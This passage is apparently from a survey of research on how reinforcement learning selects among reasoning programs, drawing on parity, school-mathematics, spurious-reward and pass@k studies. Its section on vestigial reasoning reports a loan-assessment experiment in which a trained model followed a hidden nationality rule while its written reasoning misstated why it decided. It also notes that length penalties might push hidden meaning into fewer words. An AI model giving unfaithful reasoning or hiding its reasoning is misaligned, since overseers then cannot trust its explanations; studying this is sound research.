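Tsilivis and colleagues then switched from prediction to reinforcement learning after 20,000 steps, or about 5 million strings. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and rewarded only the final answer. Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% within 20 rounds of 64 sequences each, and the responses grew from 1 token to 50. REINFORCE, an older method that weights each response by its reward minus the average reward, gave similar results. So did STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which runs SFT on the model's own correct responses and repeats the process with the new model.

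Some runs failed when GRPO started too early in the prediction phase. Their responses became longer but were not always correct. Longer responses therefore show only that the model has moved towards the long format, and it may not yet be able to carry out the steps.

STaR also became unstable when it rewarded only the final answer and sampled at a high *temperature*, which makes the output more random. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward and the lack of any penalty for wrong responses. A plausible explanation is that the randomness introduces errors into many of the long solutions, but a solution with errors still ends in the right answer half the time. STaR would then train on it as if it were correct.

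When demonstrations are rarer, the model also needs more training on prediction before reinforcement learning. With p = 0.1, all the algorithms worked for most sampling temperatures when started after 20,000 steps of prediction. With p = 0.05, none worked reliably when started after 20,000 steps, but all did better after 50,000 steps at temperatures near 1.

On shorter strings, a model trained only on prediction sometimes learns the direct rule if training goes on long enough. Some runs with 11 and 12 bits produced models that gave correct one-token answers, though with 12 bits only one run in three succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of examples needed with prediction alone, relative to prediction followed by reinforcement learning, appeared to grow exponentially between 6 and 12 bits. This trend is based on five string lengths, with very few runs at the longest, but it fits the theory.

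The two methods can therefore lead to different programs for the same task. A model trained only on prediction may eventually learn to compute a short parity in one step, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning settles on whichever reliable program it has when that training begins.

### Why greedy decoding changes at one third

The final accuracy of the greedy answers depends sharply on p. In a test with 25 bits, Tsilivis and colleagues found that models stayed at chance when p was below about 1/3 and succeeded when it was higher. This threshold follows from the first two tokens of the response.

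In a long solution, the first output token is always a copy of the first bit, because the running product after one bit is the bit itself. In a short answer, the first token is the parity, which a model that cannot compute it treats as a coin toss. Half of the short answers therefore happen to start with the same token as the long solution. The total probability of that token is

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2,

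which is more than one half for any positive p. Greedy decoding therefore always begins by copying the first bit.

The model must then either stop or continue. Of the probability that led to this point, p belongs to long solutions, which continue, and (1 − p)/2 belongs to short answers, which stop. Greedy decoding continues only if

p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3.

With p = 0.25, the model copies the first bit with probability 62.5%, then continues with probability 40% or stops with probability 60%. Greedy decoding therefore stops and gives the first bit as the parity of all 50 bits, which is right half the time. With p = 0.35, the probability of continuing is 52%, so greedy decoding goes on to solve the whole problem. A small change in the mixture moves accuracy from 50% to 100%, although the stepwise program is equally good in both models.

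The value 1/3 is specific to this format. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model on long multiplication, where some examples included the working and the rest only the answer, and they observed a threshold close to 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 here, because the short answers open with a marker that the long solutions use only at the end. The two formats therefore differ from the first token, and greedy decoding picks the more common one.

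### How filtering doubles the odds

STaR shows most clearly why the long solution takes over. Suppose a model writes long solutions with probability p and guesses otherwise. The filter keeps every long solution and half of the guesses, so the share of long solutions in the new training set is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

The filter has doubled the odds of a long solution against a short one by removing half of the short ones. SFT on the filtered set teaches the model these new proportions, but not how to guess correctly, because the guesses that passed the filter were right by luck. Only half of the model's guesses on new strings will be right, so the next round doubles the odds again.

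| Rounds of filtering | Share of long solutions | Odds, long to short | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 to 3 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 2 to 3 | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 4 to 3 | 79% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 8 to 3 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 84% | 16 to 3 | 92% | 100% |

The share of long solutions passes the 1/3 threshold after one round, so greedy accuracy jumps immediately while sampled accuracy climbs steadily. If long solutions start at 1% of the data, six rounds are enough to pass the threshold. If they start at one in a million, 19 rounds are enough, as long as each round draws enough responses to include some long solutions.

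This growth departs from Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account, in which equally correct responses keep their ratio. Starting from p = 0.25, a strict filter would leave 40% long solutions and 60% correct short answers. Further filtering would change nothing, because every response would be correct. The actual model cannot reach this optimum, because always giving the correct short answer would require computing the parity without the steps. It learns to give short answers 60% of the time but still gets half of them wrong, so the long solution keeps gaining.

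GRPO and REINFORCE favour the long solution for a similar reason. At p = 0.25, the average reward is 0.625. A long solution receives 1, which is 0.375 above the average, while a guess receives 0.5 on average, which is 0.125 below it. Updates therefore make the long solution more likely, and responses get longer even though the reward does not depend on length.

Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that responses can grow longer simply because the model learned the long solution sooner than the short one. A more common explanation for this growth is that hard problems need more computation than a network can do in a single step. That is true of some problems, but it doesn't explain the growth here, because a transformer can represent parity in one step.

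### The two theorems and their assumptions

Tsilivis and colleagues prove both parts of this account for a simplified model. Instead of a transformer, they use a series of linear predictors, with one or two for each output position. The later predictors take as input the bits, the tokens already written, and the product of the latest token with each bit.

The theorem on prediction covers values of p between 0 and 3/4. Training very probably produces a model that writes the full correct solution with a probability close to p and the correct short answer with a probability close to (1 − p)/2. This takes a number of training steps that is polynomial in the number of bits, 1/p and the inverse of the permitted error. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the first bit followed by the end marker if p is below 1/3, and the full solution if p is above 1/3.

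The theorem on reinforcement learning concerns STaR and starts from such a model with p below 1/3. Each round changes the share of long solutions from its current value q to about 2q/(1 + q). Greedy decoding produces the full solution for every string after a number of rounds that grows no faster than the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. Total training is polynomial in the number of bits as long as p falls no faster than some inverse power of that number. As far as anyone knows, training on prediction with short answers alone would need exponentially many steps.

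The proof makes the task easier than the experiments do. Its reward checks every running product in a long solution, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets no reward. Most of the transformer experiments checked only the last token. Each round of STaR in the proof also trains a model from scratch on the filtered data.

The simplified model also uses a predictor for the first output token that is linear in the bits. No linear function gives the parity of two or more bits, so the model cannot represent the direct rule, however much data it sees. This limits what the theorem can explain about the transformers, which could represent the rule but failed to find it. The evidence for that more interesting case is experimental.

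The most important assumption, in both the theorems and the experiments, is that the data already contain correct demonstrations of the whole solution. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this a natural way to view internet text, where careful explanations of a task are rare but present. If p were zero, the filter would have no long solutions to keep, and doubling their odds would still give zero. The result explains how reward can select a program that the model has already learned from prediction, but leaves open whether reward can create a missing one.

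### Noise, shortcuts and multiplication

Real explanations contain mistakes, so Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on faulty demonstrations. When they reversed the final answer in 10% or 20% of the examples, reinforcement learning worked much as before. In a harsher version, they introduced an error into each running product with a probability of 10%, and each error carried through to later products. The final answer in a 50-bit solution is then right with a probability of (1 + 0.8^50)/2, which is about 50.001%.

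The demonstrations as a whole are useless in that case, yet some combinations of algorithm and sampling temperature still produced models that solved the task. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that each step is still right 90% of the time, so a model that picks the most probable value at every step makes no errors, even though the demonstrations contain many. High temperatures hurt these runs more than runs on clean data, which fits this explanation. The demonstrations may therefore not need to be entirely correct, as long as each step is usually right.

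Another variation included two kinds of step-by-step solution. Of the 15-bit examples, 10% listed every running product, 10% listed only every second one, and the rest gave just the answer. The shorter solution has 8 tokens instead of 15, but it is harder to learn because each step multiplies in two new bits. During training on prediction, the model learned the full solutions first and the shorter ones later.

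Which solutions survived then depended on when reinforcement learning began. A model that switched to reinforcement learning after 5,000 steps learned to write almost only full solutions. One that switched after 50,000 steps reached 100% accuracy with a mixture of full and abbreviated solutions. By then the abbreviated solution was as reliable as the full one, so the reward favoured neither.

Tsilivis and colleagues then subtracted a length penalty from the reward, equal to 0.4 for a response as long as the input. The later model became accurate and brief, but the earlier one failed to learn the task. A full solution still earned 0.60 after the penalty, compared with an average of about 0.47 for a guess, so the failure must come from how training proceeded, not from a reward that favoured guessing. A length penalty is safe only when the model already has a shorter solution that works.

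Multiplication shows more clearly how little greedy accuracy can reveal. When 25% of the examples included the working, a model trained on prediction got almost no products of two 5-digit numbers right with greedy decoding. In some runs, sampled accuracy jumped to about p, the share of examples that included the working, because a guess at a 10-digit product almost never succeeds. Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy from about 0% to 100%. Someone who saw only the greedy results could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning had created the ability.

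When the numbers had 7 digits and only 10% of the examples showed the working, none of three runs learned the long solution from prediction, and reinforcement learning also failed. Reinforcement learning selects among the solutions a model produces, so correct demonstrations in the data help only if the model has already learned from them.

The same pattern appeared in Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 3B after SFT on GSM8K with the working removed from 95% of the solutions. Accuracy levelled off during SFT below that of a model trained on complete solutions, and GRPO then closed the gap with few samples. The model later exceeded that accuracy, producing solutions unlike those in the SFT data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this later gain draws on the model's pre-training, which the parity account does not cover.

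### Which working a predictor learns best

If reward can select only from what the model has learned, the kind of step-by-step working in the training data matters a great deal. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, compared different kinds of working on a single task. They gave small transformers a network of up to seven layers of points, with a weight on each connection, and trained them to find the route with the lowest total weight. The study used no reinforcement learning, so it isolates the bias that comes from training on prediction.

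Each training example contained the network, a record of the search and the answer. An efficient search finds the cheapest route to every point in one layer before moving to the next. This method, called dynamic programming, took 33 steps on average. A depth-first search follows one route as far as it can, then goes back to try others, and revises earlier results when it finds a cheaper connection. It took 58 steps on average. Both kinds of record contained only correct statements about costs and led to a cheapest route.

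With the same total number of training tokens, the models trained on depth-first searches saw about a third fewer examples because their records were longer, but they were still more accurate on new networks. The gap grew when Alberghi and colleagues gave both groups the same number of examples. Models trained without any record of the search failed on the larger networks.

Extra length alone did not produce the benefit. Searches in random order averaged 43 steps, more than the efficient ones, and gave the worst results of the three. Repeating every step of an efficient search twice raised the average to 65 steps and slightly lowered accuracy.

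Alberghi and colleagues attribute the result to how predictable the next token is. In a depth-first search, each step usually extends the route in the step before it, whereas in a layer-by-layer search many routes of the same length may be waiting, and the training data took them in random order. Models trained on depth-first searches gave higher probabilities to the tokens they chose, and across the different kinds of record, higher probabilities correlated with better answers. This correlation comes from one artificial task and a network of 28.5 million weights, and other algorithms may balance efficiency and predictability differently.

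The explanation agrees with the parity results. A running product is easy to learn because it depends on the previous token and one input bit, and a solution that skips products takes longer to learn. Training on prediction seems to favour programs whose individual steps are easy to predict, even when another program needs fewer steps.

Greedy decoding lengthened responses here, whereas it had shortened them on parity. In one set of examples, Alberghi and colleagues made the efficient search skip steps at random and repeat them later, which produced an average of 65 steps. A model trained on these examples averaged 231 steps under greedy decoding, often because it was stuck in a loop, and found an optimal route only 18% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reduced the average to 74 steps and raised accuracy to 81%. A long greedy response may therefore result from the decoding method,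 and is weak evidence of how much work the problem needs.

### Reasoning that earns reward without helping

Because every token in a response gets the same credit, reinforcement learning can also reinforce text that contributed nothing to the answer. At the first step of GRPO in the Llama experiment, the model gave 32 responses to a question about a girl's age, most of them a few words of filler followed by a guess. Only one gave the right answer, 13, and its reasoning was "could not solve the problem". Its advantage under GRPO works out to about +5.5, so training made those words more likely too.

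This phrase should fade as training continues, because it does not usually accompany right answers. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that other useless text can survive. If a passage tended to appear in successful responses at some stage of training, reward will have made it more common, whether or not it caused the success. The model may later learn to find the answer without the passage, but a reward for the answer alone does not train the model to remove it. The essay compares such passages to vestigial organs, which remain after losing their function.

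Its main evidence comes from an experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO to assess loan applications and write out its reasoning before each recommendation. Without being told the rule, it was rewarded for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one. On 2,000 new applications, the trained model followed this rule 99.5% of the time. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, but never gave it as a reason.

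For *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, and 81.3% with instructions that did not ask for an analysis. The essay concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

That reading is too generous because half of the recommendations would match the rule by chance. The model therefore lost between about a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may have caused some of the loss, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from a loss of useful reasoning.

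Another test by Arditi and colleagues counts against the essay more directly. In 1,200 cases where the reasoning did not mention nationality, they changed the applicant's nationality and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had ignored its reasoning and relied only on nationality, nearly all of them should have changed.

One pair of responses shows how the model's written reasoning could contribute to its decision. The model called a $1,090 gap between a Canadian's expenses and his income a minor concern, but treated the same shortfall as a serious risk for an American with identical finances. The reasoning was a misleading account of why the model decided as it did, but it was still part of how the model reached its recommendation.

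A comment published with *Do models say what they learn?* objects that this test is also unnatural. During training, the reasoning and the nationality always supported the same recommendation, so the model never had to learn which to follow when they conflict. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the test that removes the reasoning. Together, the two tests suggest that the model could reach its recommendation in two ways, through the reasoning text or directly from the application, and that it mostly followed the text when there was any.

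The broader claim that reward strengthens whatever accompanies success has somewhat better support. Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other hidden rules, based on attributes such as age, occupation and income. After training, the model tended to give an attribute as a reason more often if doing so had correlated with right answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were small, and another language model judged what counted as a reason. Arditi and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it covers only one model.

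The parity experiment with abbreviated solutions gives the clearest evidence that reward leaves unnecessary steps in place. After 50,000 steps of training on prediction, the model could solve the task in 8 tokens, but after reinforcement learning it still often wrote out all 15. A length penalty removed the extra tokens. Readers of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* made the same point about useless reasoning in general, and its author agreed that a length penalty would probably prevent it but might encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

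Reasoning can therefore become vestigial only if the model can learn to do without it. A rule that maps "Canadian" to "approve" needs only one step, so a model can soon skip its reasoning. On a 50-bit parity, a model that skips the working can only guess, and each wrong guess makes it more likely to do the working next time.

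## School mathematics learned in three solution formats

In the parity experiments, one program was always right and the other did no better than chance, so reward favoured the first. Many real problems have several methods that each work some of the time. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Echo Chamber*, using school word problems. They trained language models from scratch on solutions in three formats, then applied reinforcement learning and recorded which format the models kept using.

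They trained from scratch because the developers of most base models do not publish their training data. When reinforcement learning changes such a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the new behaviour was already in the data.

### How the formats were told apart

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Their training text included general mathematical documents and up to three sets of questions with answers, in amounts that varied between models. Other language models had written the answers.

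| Question set | Size | Author of the answers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Python code in a function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code between a distinctive pair of tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Words and equations |

Suppose someone has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more. A code answer stores 18/2 and 20 as variables and adds them, while a natural-language answer explains that 9 crayons are left and that 9 + 20 = 29.

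Zhao and colleagues tracked the formats by searching each response for the TinyGSM function name and the OpenMathInstruct1 tags. They counted everything else as natural language, including any garbled responses. They marked code answers by running the code and comparing the result with the correct number.

The researchers ran reinforcement learning on the GSM8K training questions and rewarded only correct answers. They mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. They measured the model's solution formats and accuracy on the GSM8K test questions.

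### One format takes over

A 150-million-parameter model that had been trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM code within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions). Its accuracy rose fastest during this switch.

Zhao and colleagues also drew 64 answers to each question. The share of questions on which the most common answer was right, called majority@64, rose by about 5%. The share with at least one right answer, called pass@64, fell slightly towards the end of training. One would expect a loss of variety to cause both changes. If a model can solve a question only in words, it can no longer solve that question once it stops answering in words, even as its usual answers become more reliable.

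With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the model still preferred TinyGSM code but kept some natural-language answers. Its accuracy on single answers was about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave similar results to a coefficient of 0.001.

Reinforcement learning also made the answers more uniform within a format. Zhao and colleagues trained one small model on TinyGSM alone and found that PPO still improved it. Its code increasingly followed the conventions of the training set, such as copying the question into a comment at the top, and it came to use one kind of quotation mark. The choice of quotation mark cannot affect the code's result, so this is another harmless habit that became more common as the model improved.

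The algorithm affected how firmly one format took over. With GRPO, one format also usually took over, but less smoothly. In one run, natural language seemed about to take over when the model switched to TinyGSM code, and accuracy dropped during the switch before recovering. Expert iteration, a method similar to STaR, produced only a mild shift over three rounds. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because each round restarted from the original base model.

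### Accuracy at the start and the eventual winner

In most runs with small models, the format that took over was the one with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning, even if another format was more common. One small model was trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM code was more accurate and took over within the first epoch.

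The filtering argument from the parity experiments explains how a minority format can become the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that TinyGSM code is right twice as often as the other format. If neither format's accuracy changes, each round of filtering doubles the ratio of TinyGSM code to the other format. A ratio of 28:62 would become 448:62 after four rounds.

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 training data from four passes to eight. The new base model used the formats in similar proportions, and TinyGSM code was still more accurate. This time, reinforcement learning made the OpenMathInstruct1 format dominant. The final model was less accurate than the one with four passes, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

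One possible cause is that the reward came from training questions while the reported accuracy came from test questions. Mixtral generated OpenMathInstruct1 from the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of harder competition problems. After eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the model may have memorized enough solutions for that format to earn more reward in training than TinyGSM code, despite doing worse on new questions. TinyGSM also derives from GSM8K training questions, but the model saw it only once. Measuring each format's accuracy on the training questions would test this explanation.

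Alternatively, the OpenMathInstruct1 format may have improved faster once reinforcement learning began. The odds between two formats depend on how often each succeeds at that moment, so an early lead can disappear. In either case, the claim that reward selects the best program needs qualifying. Reward strengthens whichever program succeeds more often on the training questions as the model changes, which may not be the one that was best beforehand or the one that works best on new questions.

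### Larger models and natural language

The larger models ended up using different formats from the smaller ones. With all three sets in the data, the 1-billion-parameter model switched to natural language, although it used natural language least at the start and was more accurate with TinyGSM code. It also ended up using natural language when the data contained only TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2. When there was no natural-language question set, it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

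| Parameters | Question sets | More accurate at the start | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | All three | TinyGSM | Natural language |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM | Natural language |

The large model finished well ahead of the small one trained on the same data, so this time the initially less accurate format led to a good result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at getting answers right in natural language, while a small one relies on simpler, more predictable code. That would explain the final preference, but not why natural language overtook a format that was more accurate at first. Faster improvement during training would explain this, but the experiment does not test that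 separately.

The results show that the same data and reward can lead to different programs in models of different sizes. Two sizes are too few to establish a general trend towards natural language.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone also improved the large models' scores on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from MATH. The model trained with all three question sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, and one with TinyGSM as its only question set rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. Switching between question-set formats is unlikely to explain the second gain, because that model's training data contained only one such format.

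### Random and wrong rewards

Zhao and colleagues always rewarded correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
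|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had been the model's most common | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, usually did not improve or got worse when trained with the same random or wrong rewards.

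Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain from random rewards.

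An experiment without training supports this account. When Shao and colleagues made each response begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution, the model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that does worse with code than without it, dropped from 41.6% to 22.2% with the same opening sentence.

Rewarding wrong answers led Qwen2.5-7B to write less code and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write more, which moved each model towards the method that worked better for it. Wrong answers can evidently still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the correct answer, so the responses that end in them contain mostly sound reasoning.

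Random rewards carry no information, and GRPO's advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's cap on probability changes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. The random pushes cancel on average until the probability crosses a limit, when clipping leaves a net push back towards the allowed range. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token at 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Its only net push is therefore upwards, so clipping makes probable tokens more probable whatever the reward.

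When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, neither code reasoning nor accuracy rose consistently, although they went up or down by chance in individual runs. On this account, reinforcement learning only strengthened habits the model had learned from prediction, and those habits determined the result.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

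This is strong evidence that the training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. To test whether memorisation also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of 5 and 10 steps, which no model could have seen. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards that favoured wrong results quickly destroyed its performance.

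However, long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than the risk of memorisation. They offer less choice of method, so a random reward may have less to amplify. The accurate reward also gave partial credit for close answers, because exact answers were too rare. Shao and colleagues also reported results on AIME 2025, an examination written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

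Part of the original gain may also reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially lowers the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought the model back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team as the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised ones, and listed *Spurious Rewards* among those with discrepancies.

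### The dispute in 2026

Two papers at machine-learning conferences in 2026 reached different conclusions about contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the model became more confident of the correct answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became less confident of the answers and also worse at predicting the text. Yan and colleagues traced the recall of answers to Qwen's middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of particular neurons there.

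Yan and colleagues assume part of their conclusion by treating as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that switched to a better solution method would also get some questions right that it had previously got wrong. On LiveMathBench, which they use as a clean comparison, accuracy rose slightly and the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so even by their account memorisation is not the only effect.

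Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that contamination cannot explain the gains. They found that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. In one run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. A smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model did not gain as much. But they also say that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement does not rule out memorisation.

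Their evidence against the clipping explanation is stronger. In repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, contrary to what Shao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the main learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less persuasive because the main signal averages to zero under random rewards, while a small bias in one direction can accumulate over many updates.

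Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit because random marks do less damage when most answers are right. If 12 of 16 answers are right, correct marks give the right answers a combined advantage of 3 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random marks give them zero on average, so the expected damage is 3, the entire signal. The theory may explain why training is steadier in strong models, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

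Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but Shao and colleagues have made their original claim more modest. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that spurious rewards must somehow bring out useful reasoning from pre-training, and left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they propose clipping as the explanation and state that the large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

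The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. In one such comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 7.7 points higher on MATH-500 after training with correct rewards than after training with random ones.

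## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model lacks

In the parity and school mathematics experiments, models learned several programs from prediction, and reinforcement learning selected among them. Researchers disagree about whether it can also produce new ones. A reasoning model often solves problems that its base model nearly always gets wrong, but the base model might solve them once in several hundred attempts.

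In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models given many attempts eventually solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but several later papers dispute its result.

### Pass@k and its arithmetic

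*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, which a base model solves with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. Reinforcement learning changes these to 1 and 0.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
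|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds almost twice as often as the base model on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem. The base model overtakes it once both are allowed four attempts.

Training can lose a rare solution if it never appears in the model's sampled answers. If the model samples eight answers to the second problem, all eight are wrong 85% of the time. That problem then provides no learning signal for GRPO, but updates from other problems still change how the model answers.

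An estimate of pass@k from only k answers would be noisy, so Yue and colleagues sampled a larger number of answers, n, and counted the correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them correct, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH questions, without prior SFT. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On all six sets of test problems, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its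 trained version at k = 128.

The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with diagrams, although the starting models in those tests had already been through SFT. It also held for two models known for strong results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which began almost 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

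| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, before most of the narrowing. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems.

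The paper's results with other algorithms support a milder conclusion than its headline. Narrowing is common in these experiments, but a model can become much more reliable without it. With PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++, three alternatives to GRPO, pass@1 on the new problems rose to between 26.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 was at least 69.2%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

The obvious remedies did not help much. When the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k was still lower than the base model's at large k. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made pass@128 much lower, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable.

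### The case for reweighting

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning only redistributes probability comes from individual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved. If training had taught new methods, we would expect more problems that only the trained model could solve.

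Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's *perplexity* (the exponential of its average log loss per token) on the trained model's responses. It was as low as on the base model's own most typical answers. However, this test used only two problems, and perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model would find a solution. Low perplexity means that the base model gives each token a fairly high probability on average, given the tokens before it, but these probabilities multiply over a long response. A response of 1,000 tokens with a very low perplexity of 1.2 still has a probability of about 10^−79.

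Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the resulting model scored higher than the base model at every k. A network of this size can evidently learn more solutions than the base model has. On this view, reinforcement learning adds few solutions because the model generates all the examples it trains on.

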